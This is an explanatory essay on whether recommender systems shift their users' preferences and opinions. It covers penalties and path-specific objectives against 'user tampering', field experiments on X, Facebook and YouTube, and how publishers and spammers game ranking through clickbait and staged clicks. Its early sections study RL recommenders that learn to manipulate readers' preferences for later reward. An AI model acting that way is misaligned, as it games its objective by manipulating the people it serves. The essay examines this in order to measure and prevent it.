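In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that operators estimate, before deploying a recommender, how it will change users' preferences. The operator trains a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose. The network infers each person's preferences over time and learns how they tend to develop. The operator can then simulate how the same people's preferences would change under a new recommender. Inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption about how people choose, but the researchers found that the method still worked fairly well when that assumption was somewhat wrong.

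An operator also needs a way to judge the predicted changes. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good ones. They define "safe shifts", changes that seem unlikely to be a problem, and penalise departures from them. One reference point is no change at all from the person's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if the person saw random recommendations, which the researchers use as an approximation of having no recommender. The new objective adds three scores for each item the person chooses:

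score = value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under preferences after random recommendations

Suppose a recommender has given someone a taste for crime stories. A crime story is worth 0.8 to them now but would have been worth 0.2 under either of the other sets of preferences, so its scores add up to 1.2. A court report worth 0.5 under all three totals 1.5 and ranks first. Ranking by current preferences alone would put the crime story first.

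Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences tended to become easier to satisfy. They also made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so that a recommender could gain by shifting people toward those preferences. The table shows the recommenders' total scores when trained directly on these users. The unpenalised systems maximised only the score in the first row.

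| Measure | Myopic | RL | Myopic, penalised | RL, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Ordinary RL achieved the highest engagement, but people would have found its recommendations worthless by their original preferences. It shifted those preferences strongly towards one region. The myopic recommender did the same, but less strongly. The penalty largely prevented this shift in the RL system but reduced its engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, though few publishers would consider it so.

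In practice, an operator would have to train and test on a learned model of users, not on the users themselves. When the researchers did this, the penalised RL system still scored 15.52 with the true simulated users, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But under the learned model, the unpenalised system scored 7.17, more than twice its true score. The estimates put the two systems in the right order but made the worse one look much safer than it was. Real people are harder to predict than simulated ones, and the researchers acknowledge that they designed the environment so that RL would act on its incentive.

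### Giving the recommender no credit for the change

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive without penalising change. They call part of an environment "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate influence over it can easily do harm. Political beliefs may be an example. A path-specific objective counts only the reward that a recommendation brings through paths that avoid the delicate part. In the diagram by Kasirzadeh and Evans, this objective removes the path through the reader's opinions and keeps the one through recorded clicks.

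The system calculates it by estimating how the reader's preferences would develop under some default, such as random recommendations, and predicting later clicks as though they had developed that way. In the polarisation example, it could keep the predicted click rate for agreeable posts at 40 per cent whatever it shows. Showing an opposing post then loses 0.30 clicks and gains none later, so the system has no incentive to show one. If the reader becomes more partisan for some other reason, the system can still respond to their new tastes.

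Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service from Krueger's paper. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they consider it fair to win loyalty through good service. They tried three ways of estimating the default: random recommendations, a small steady change in each reader's favourite topic, and no change. All three slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and none added more than 15 per cent to training time.

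However, none of them stopped the drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they like, and in this simulation each showing increases their interest, so tastes change even when the system has no incentive to change them. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a recommender safe only if unintended influence rarely does harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may meet this condition because they already withstand pressure from many directions, but say this is hard to prove.

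The method also requires knowing how many clicks a recommendation would have received if the reader's opinions had taken a different course. Live tests alone can estimate this only for effects one step ahead. For later effects, a publisher needs a simulator or further assumptions about readers.

The simplest assumption is that preferences stay fixed, but it can fail people whose tastes change on their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender. A recommender that relies on an old model of this person's tastes would keep showing them too little political content. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest another design, in which the part of the system that represents the reader's interests doesn't use RL, while parts that represent other groups, such as content creators, may plan ahead.

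### Who decides that a change is unwanted

Every remedy needs a standard for judging changes to the reader, and people can reasonably disagree about what it should be. Bob would have objected to becoming a conspiracy theorist, but afterwards he would object to losing the theories. The same numbers could also apply to a change most people would welcome, such as learning to enjoy difficult journalism, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the mathematics alone.

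In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Accepts any change that the changed person approves of |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences and leave the person unhappy |
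| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Still rewards some harmful influence, such as clickbait |
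| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

The natural-shifts objective includes the approach that Carroll and colleagues had proposed two years earlier, so the criticism applies to their own method too. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory that settles every conflict between a person's past and present selves, and the researchers still hope AI systems can make similarly acceptable compromises.

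*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers one such compromise, called bounded influence. The method compares how a person's preferences would develop under a proposed policy and a baseline policy, then limits both the shift at any single step and the total shift over a period. Small or gradual changes remain possible. But the limits apply to the size and speed of a change, so a reader slowly learning to follow economic news could reach them as easily as one becoming a partisan.

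The result also depends on the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a suitable one varies with culture and a person's stage of development. Random articles are a poor baseline for a newspaper because newspapers have never chosen articles at random. The front page its editors would have made is closer to what readers would see without a recommender, but editors influence readers too.

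## Do deployed feeds change their readers?

The simulations of user tampering are built on the assumption that recommendations can change what people think. Experiments on real feeds can test this assumption, but three claims are easy to confuse: that a feed changes what people see, that it changes what they think, and that it was trained to change what they think.

To show that a feed changes what people see, researchers only need to compare it with another feed. The 2023 Twitter audit did this with a chronological list. Other studies use bots that pose as users. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used bots to open YouTube's French news section in more than 12,000 sessions during the 2022 presidential campaign and let autoplay choose the next four videos. Another audit, *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential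 race* (2025), states its finding in its title. Because bots have no opinions, they can't be used to test whether a skewed feed persuades anyone.

Testing whether deployed feeds change their readers requires surveying real people and randomly assigning them to feeds, because people who choose an algorithmic feed may already think differently from those who avoid one.

The claim that a recommender has learned through training to shift readers' opinions requires evidence that its objective rewards those shifts and that it makes different recommendations as a result. An experiment could find that a feed moves all its readers politically to the right without showing either, because a system that only predicts the next click can shift opinions as a side effect.

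### Seven weeks on X

The best evidence that a deployed feed changes opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In July 2023, the researchers recruited active X users in the United States through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic or chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They ran the study without X's involvement, and 4,965 people completed it.

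Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithm. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who kept their usual one.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
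| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows at least one political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last, which narrowly misses the usual threshold, and none of the effects of switching it off are significant. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about 5 per cent of the other participants.

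The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The shift in opinions appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. News organisations wrote 26.7 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3 per cent in the algorithmic one. After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers estimated that the news organisations' share was 58 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed. Between the chronological and algorithmic feeds, political activists' share rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent and entertainment accounts' from 42.4 to 51.6 per cent. Conservative posts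 rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent, and liberal posts from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent.

X's algorithm cut the share of posts from liberal and conservative news outlets by about the same proportion. Liberal outlets fell from 8.5 to 3.7 per cent of posts, and conservative ones from 3.2 to 1.3 per cent. In the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), Roland Hodler, one of the researchers, calls it shocking that the algorithm promotes simplistic statements by activists over high-quality journalism. However, the study sorted posts by account type and political leaning and did not rate their quality.

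### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people keep following the accounts they discover through the algorithm. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day. The algorithm then shows them three activists who each post ten times a day, and they follow all three. If they switch to the chronological feed, 30 of the day's 130 posts, or 23 per cent, will still come from those activists.

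The data fit this explanation. Among people new to the algorithm, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the newcomers had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left it. There was no such difference before the experiment. The feed comparison covers only the minority who ran the browser extension.

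A press summary, Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), goes further and says the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. But the experiment did not follow anyone who switched to the algorithmic feed and then back. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence partly from longstanding users of the algorithmic feed, whose opinions and choice of accounts to follow barely changed when they switched to the chronological one.

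People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and better educated than the other group, and more of them used X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could explain some of the asymmetry. They also did not randomly assign people to follow activists, so they can't prove that the new follows caused the new opinions.

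### What the Meta experiments could detect

Three years earlier, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta had tested only the switch away from the algorithm. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

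People on the chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the parties did not change detectably.

Of two related experiments on Facebook, one removed reshared posts and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a detectable effect on polarisation, although people who saw no reshares knew less about the news. A later paper from the same project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), reports that cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of them.

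These results conflict with the X study less than they seem to. The Meta experiments and the X study both found no effect on attitudes from switching the algorithm off, and neither found an effect on affective polarisation. If Facebook's algorithm had already shaped people's opinions and the pages they followed, three months without it might not have undone the change. The Meta experiments can't show whether the algorithm had this earlier influence, because they didn't include people who were new to it.

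Meta also changed Facebook's algorithm during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point to 63 emergency measures introduced around the election, some of them to make untrustworthy news less visible. They estimate that untrustworthy news fell by about 24 per cent as a share of news views. Guess and colleagues had found 41 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24 per cent fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22 per cent less than the chronological feed. This figure is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and the measures did not cover the whole experiment. The criticism mainly concerns what people saw, but it also means that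 the study did not compare the chronological feed with Facebook's normal one.

The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) argues that the experiments were too small and too short to settle whether social media polarises a country. Participants answered the polarisation questions after an average of about six weeks, and their friends' feeds stayed the same. The experiments could reliably detect effects of about 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarisation in the United States rose by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. Cunningham roughly estimates that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, so an effect of 0.03 would correspond to 0.3 to 0.6 nationally. He still doubts that social media is the main cause, partly because polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed.

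*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, as saying that Meta set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

A feed might affect people more through particular kinds of post than through its overall ranking method. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025.

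The researchers wrote a browser extension that sent each participant's feed to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four counted as hostile. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

After three days of normal use, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other it added about 11 hostile posts a day from other participants' feeds, raising exposure by 23 per cent. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

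People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the national trend. People also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few probably guessed what the researchers were testing.

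This is strong evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show that X's own ranking polarises people, because the researchers decided which posts to move. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation when they tested X's actual algorithm, perhaps because switching between X's two feeds changes the amount of hostile content by much less than 91 per cent.

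Piccardi and colleagues suggest that X probably amplifies hostile posts already, since political posts attract more engagement than other posts. But they also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so any amplification from engagement would favour political posts in general rather than hostile ones in particular. Cutting hostile posts did not significantly change how long people used X or how often they liked and shared posts, although the study could have missed small differences.

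A longer experiment found a smaller effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The Meta experiments would probably not have detected an effect that small. The browser extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used their phones saw the ordinary feeds there.

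### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 bots to test YouTube, the usual example of a recommender that leads people to extremes, in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. YouTube recommended videos that matched the bots' apparent politics, and for right-leaning bots the match grew closer as the bots followed more recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme on average, but a growing share came from conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels.

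To test whether such recommendations change opinions, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, each person watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four recommendations, continuing for up to five videos. Some people were offered two videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and two on the opposite side, while others were offered three on the same side and one on the opposite side.

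The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. Random choice would have produced a difference of about 12 points in each case, because the slanted lists contained more videos from one side.

Opinions hardly changed, with only two groups showing statistically significant shifts, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments could reliably detect changes of about 0.02 to 0.04, so they probably did not miss a large immediate effect. Among political moderates, whether the first video was liberal or conservative made more difference, which suggests the survey could detect a change in opinion when there was one.

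In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues showed people a fixed series of videos, which became steadily more extreme for some of them. The researchers again found little evidence of the expected effect on attitudes. Participants spent an average of only 23 minutes on the site, so the study can't rule out effects from months of viewing, or on a small number of vulnerable people.

### What carries over to news sites and apps

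X's algorithm showed people more posts from activists and fewer from news organisations, and it introduced them to accounts they went on to follow. A newspaper's app does neither, because almost everything it recommends comes from its own newsroom. We can therefore infer little about a newspaper such as Aftenposten from the size or direction of the effect on X.

A newspaper also has no close equivalent to X's list of followed accounts. It keeps a record of each reader's clicks, which can influence recommendations for weeks or months, but it would stop using that record if it turned personalisation off. X's chronological feed, by contrast, consists entirely of posts from accounts the user follows. I therefore expect past recommendations to have a weaker lasting effect on a news site, unless the reader's own interests have changed.

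Aggregators such as Google News are more like X, because their ranking can change the balance between publishers. Research on them, too, has often examined only what people see. For example, *Burst of the Filter Bubble?* (Haim, Graefe and Brosius, 2018) studied how personalisation affected the diversity of Google News, but not what its readers came to believe.

The change in priorities could carry over to news apps. An app that shows someone a crime story every morning might make crime seem more important to them, whether or not they follow anyone. The YouTube experiments are a better guide here than the X study, since participants chose from a short list and had no friends or followed accounts on the site. The experiments suggest that any effect on opinions from a single session would be small, but they provide little evidence about the effect of reading a newspaper every day for years.

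The live trials of Aftenposten's formula, MSN's bandit and DRN measured behaviour such as clicks and visits, but did not report whether readers' opinions changed.

Researchers have studied effects on opinions and knowledge in experiments outside working news services. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that divided 750 people among three news recommenders and a version without recommendations. All three recommenders matched articles by content, and two also used the articles' emotional tone. The experiment found only limited evidence of polarisation. People who spent longer with the recommender that favoured negative articles became more hostile to the other side, but they chose how long to read, so the recommender may not have caused the difference.

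Simulations can't show whether deployed feeds change their readers. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) finds that simulated readers' preferences become more radical over time, but its model assumes that the news people read influences their political preferences.

### No study shows a feed learning to change opinions for later reward

No published study has shown a deployed recommender learning to shift people's opinions because doing so increases its later reward. Gauthier and colleagues come closest, but they compared X's two feeds without examining how X had trained its algorithm. They found that the algorithm increased engagement and changed opinions, but did not show that the change in opinions increased engagement.

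Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He suggests that the change in opinions may be a by-product of ranking for attention. On this view, the most engaging political posts on X in 2023 were conservative, and the algorithm would have promoted liberal ones if they had been more engaging. The formulas that Twitter and X have published fit this explanation, because they don't reward changing the user's politics.

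Another possibility is that X's owner wanted a conservative tilt. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences, but also cite an earlier study that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. If people at X chose the tilt, it would not show that the software had learned to improve its results by changing its users.

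The evidence is missing partly because researchers have studied opinions and long-term rewards on different systems. Kuaishou's RL system for user retention could in principle earn a higher reward by changing its users, but its published tests measure retention and use. The experiments that measured political opinions covered feeds with no known reward for changing those opinions.

A company could close this gap with an experiment on its own service. It would train one recommender to maximize all later clicks and another to maximize only the clicks expected if the reader's opinions had stayed the same, a method proposed by Farquhar and colleagues. It would then assign readers to one or the other for several months and survey their opinions before and after. If the first recommender changed opinions more, and the readers it changed went on to click more, that would be good evidence of user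 tampering. Outside researchers can't run this test with a browser extension, because they would need to retrain the recommender.

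## How publishers and spammers adapt to the ranking

When a platform changes its ranking for everyone, publishers have a reason to write different articles. A site funded by advertising earns money from each visit, and the ranking affects which articles get visits and therefore which ones make money. An experiment that moves only a few thousand people to a different feed leaves the supply of articles unchanged.

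Suppose a website earns £10 for every 1,000 visits. Its reporter spends two days checking a change to state pensions, at a cost of £400, and a recommender sends the article 30,000 readers. The website earns £300, so it loses £100 on the article. Another site invents a pension change, has a language model write it up for £1, gets the same 30,000 readers and makes £299. If the recommender keeps sending both kinds of article the same traffic, there will soon be more invented articles and fewer checked ones.

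### A model of clickbait and quality

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, work out where this kind of competition leads. In their model, each publisher produces one article and chooses how much to invest in quality and how far to use tricks such as sensational headlines. Both attract engagement, but tricks are the cheaper way to get it. In the simplest version,

engagement = quality + tricks

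cost to the publisher = quality + γ × tricks

benefit to the reader = quality − tricks/t + α

where γ is the cost of one unit of tricks (at least 0 and less than 1), t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, and α is the benefit of an article that took no effort at all. Readers refuse any article with a negative benefit. The recommender shows each reader the most engaging article that the reader would accept, and its publisher earns 1.

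If t and α are both 1, an article of zero quality can contain one unit of tricks before readers refuse it, and each further unit of tricks requires another unit of quality. The best articles therefore also contain the most tricks. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that quality and tricks increase together rather than replacing each other.

The next table applies these formulas to two publishers competing for identical readers, again with t and α set to 1. Each publisher follows the strategy that works best against the other's.

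| What the platform rewards | Average quality of the article read | Average benefit to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, when tricks are free | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, when tricks cost half as much as quality | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 1.00 |

When tricks take no effort, publishers write articles as good under engagement ranking as they would under quality ranking, but the tricks cancel out the reader's entire gain. Readers do better with random recommendations, which give publishers no reason to use tricks. This result depends on α, the value to readers of an article written without effort. If α is zero, readers gain nothing from either engagement ranking or random recommendations.

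The second row shows that quality falls when tricks become more expensive. The two publishers compete until they spend, on average, as much as they expect to earn, so whatever they spend on tricks leaves less for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that a platform might improve its content by publishing its ranking formula, as X has done, because publishers would no longer waste effort working out how to game it.

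That advice depends on readers being alike. When readers differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, each publisher may aim at one small group and invest little in quality. The researchers construct a case with N such groups in which average quality is at most 1/N under engagement ranking, even when tricks are free, compared with 2/3 when the platform rewards quality. They also prove that ranking by engagement can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality, although this can't happen in the model when all readers are the same. With two kinds of reader, ranking by engagement can do better or worse than recommending at random.

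The researchers used data from the 2023 Twitter audit to test whether quality and tricks were correlated. They used the tweet author's anger as a proxy for tricks and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a poor measure of quality here because a tweet may get them for its anger.

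The model also assumes that readers know what an article is worth to them before they accept it. Clickbait often works because readers don't know this in advance, and someone who believes a made-up story about pensions may never learn that it was false. The model therefore describes a sound article with an exaggerated headline better than it describes a hoax.

### Facebook's points for conversation

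In January 2018, Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" and put friends and family ahead of publishers. He warned publishers that their traffic could fall, but said pages whose posts prompted conversations between friends would lose less. He also said Facebook would demote posts that goaded people into commenting.

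The company also had a commercial reason. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents.

Facebook's engineers put together the first version of the new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, in just over a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how they chose the points. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used earlier experiments to estimate how likes and comments affected people's willingness to post again. These were the main values:

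| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units. It then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. An insult of five different words from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points. The survey questions covered types of interaction and who took part, but the documents don't mention any questions about the content of the posts or comments.

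In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed post listing things that almost all white people are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments were significant and none of the shares had added text, the post earned 545,000 points before any reduction for interactions between strangers. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

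He had a stake in this because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 per cent in the first half of the year. Other publishers had lost more, including Breitbart (46 per cent) and the local news site Topix (53 per cent). These losses made the remaining traffic more valuable, and publishers could see from the points how to get it.

Facebook's researchers took the complaint seriously. In a November 2018 memo, one of them reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and that the same pattern held for 13 other publishers and websites. This is a correlation, and a story about a scandal might attract both clicks and angry comments regardless of the ranking. But the researcher also saw the incentive for publishers, and predicted that some would do the right thing while others would maximise profit at their audience's expense.

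Political parties described a similar pressure. In an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

The documents are good evidence of what publishers and parties told Facebook and what its staff concluded, but weaker evidence of how much the content changed, because the parties estimated the change themselves and had reason to blame the algorithm for tactics they had chosen.

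By Facebook's own measures, the change partly worked. It slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. Reports conflict on time spent. The memos seen by Hagey and Horwitz show that it fell, while a 2019 note quoted by Metz lists it among the measures that rose. But when Facebook surveyed its users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. Facebook had replaced time spent with MSI to capture value that time spent missed, but MSI failed in the same way.

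### What Facebook fixed and what it left alone

Facebook staff traced much of the trouble to reshares, where they found a disproportionate amount of misinformation and violent content. One part of the algorithm, called downstream MSI, raised a post's rank if Facebook predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. A post could therefore move up someone's feed because it was likely to start arguments among people that person had never met.

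In tests, weakening this component for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When the team proposed extending it to other subjects, Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to a memo. Facebook was judging a correction to its objective, MSI, by its effect on MSI, so a correction that worked by reducing heated comments would be hard to get approved.

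Facebook also reduced the value of the angry reaction, first to 1.5 points and then, in plans for October 2020, to zero. Staff had also considered 0.5 and asked the communications department which number would be "more externally defendable". In 2021 Facebook began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Its head of ranking, Lars Backstrom, said the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

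Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that these had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to a claim about polarisation in general, but it doesn't address Peretti's narrower complaint that the points rewarded publishers for making divisive posts. Another spokesperson told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. The spokesperson also said that Facebook had tested several versions before the launch.

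### Invented pension rules on Google Discover

Google Discover, a feed on Android phones and in Google's apps, shows articles, videos and social media posts chosen without human editors. It has become a major source of income for publishers. By August 2025, it supplied more than two thirds of the traffic that the world's largest news sites received from Google, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat.

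In the autumn of 2025, invented stories about British pensions and driving licences were among the most widely shown articles in Google Discover's UK feed. Waugh (2025), in *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform*, reported that a false article about new driving rules for people over 62 had an estimated 41 million views. Two others, about the pension age, had more than 10 million views, though it is unclear from the report whether that figure is combined or for each article. The articles came from websites with no record as news publishers, and Google's AI-written search summaries repeated some of the false information.

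The estimates come from Marfeel and Newzdash, two tools that track what Discover shows. The estimates count appearances in the feed, not people who opened or believed a story, and they are imprecise because Discover personalises the feed. Malcolm Coles, the consultant who found the stories, said he had never known the tools to overestimate on this scale.

The spammers put a lot of advertising on their sites and chose their subjects well. Legitimate British publishers were already getting reliable traffic from stories about pension changes, so the spammers could see what people clicked on. Google also earned money, since about one in six items in the feed was an advertisement.

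Google replied that its systems kept the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. Two weeks later, a new false story about free television licences for people over 60 topped the rankings, visible to 2.95 million people. It came from a site named after a solar power project. Another site that published such stories had the name of a school. Google said it was "actively working on a fix" (Waugh, 2025, *Google promises Discover 'fix' as more fake AI stories top rankings*).

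### How early clicks and borrowed reputations open the way

A new article has no clicks, so a recommender has to rank it by its first few readers' responses, its content or its publisher's record. Spammers reportedly found ways to fake two of these signals. Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist, had identified about 8,300 AI-generated news sites in French by November 2025. He told Waugh that many operators buy expired domain names that Google News or Discover used to feature. They then look for trending subjects, generate several articles on each and add large pictures and clickbait headlines.

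Spammers start an article off with what they call a spark, posting the link in Facebook groups or paying click farms to open it so that the article looks popular. Google did not address this claim in its replies to Waugh. In *Google Discover fixing fake AI spam problem*, Schwartz describes the use of expired domains as a theory but notes that the trick is old in web search.

A simple formula, which is not Google's, shows why a spark could work. Suppose a feed estimates an article's CTR as

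(clicks + 5) / (times shown + 100)

so that every article starts at 5 per cent. An honest report gets 4 clicks from its first 100 showings, and its estimate slips to 4.5 per cent. A hoax with the same appeal gets 4 real clicks and 30 staged ones from 130 showings, which lifts its estimate to 17 per cent and wins it a large audience. If real readers then click only 4 per cent of the time, the estimate drops to 4.3 per cent after another 10,000 showings.

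Under this formula, spammers' staged clicks help an article only at the start. To stay near the top for millions of showings, a hoax must also have a headline that real people want to open, because the ranking rewards their clicks.

A publisher's record could provide some protection. If the feed started its estimate for unknown sites at 1 per cent instead of 5, and gave that estimate more weight, a hoax would need many more staged clicks. But a new local newspaper would face the same obstacle, and a spammer who bought an expired domain might avoid it by inheriting the trust its former owner had earned. Coles suggested either limiting Discover to trusted publishers again or adding much stronger checks on accuracy. Limiting Discover would also keep out honest newcomers, while stronger checks would require software to recognise a false claim about pensions, which is harder than counting clicks.

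### What Google changed and whether it worked

Google's first major announcement after the promised fix was an update in February 2026. Google (2026) said the update would show more local content, reduce sensational content and clickbait, and favour websites with expertise in a subject. For example, a local news site with a dedicated gardening section could qualify as having expertise in gardening, but a film review site with a single gardening article probably would not. By the same logic, a solar project's website should rank poorly for stories about television licences. The update took 21 days to roll out and was the first Google had announced for Discover alone, Search Engine Land (2026) reported. It initially covered only English-language users in the United States, but the best-documented hoaxes had been in Britain and France.

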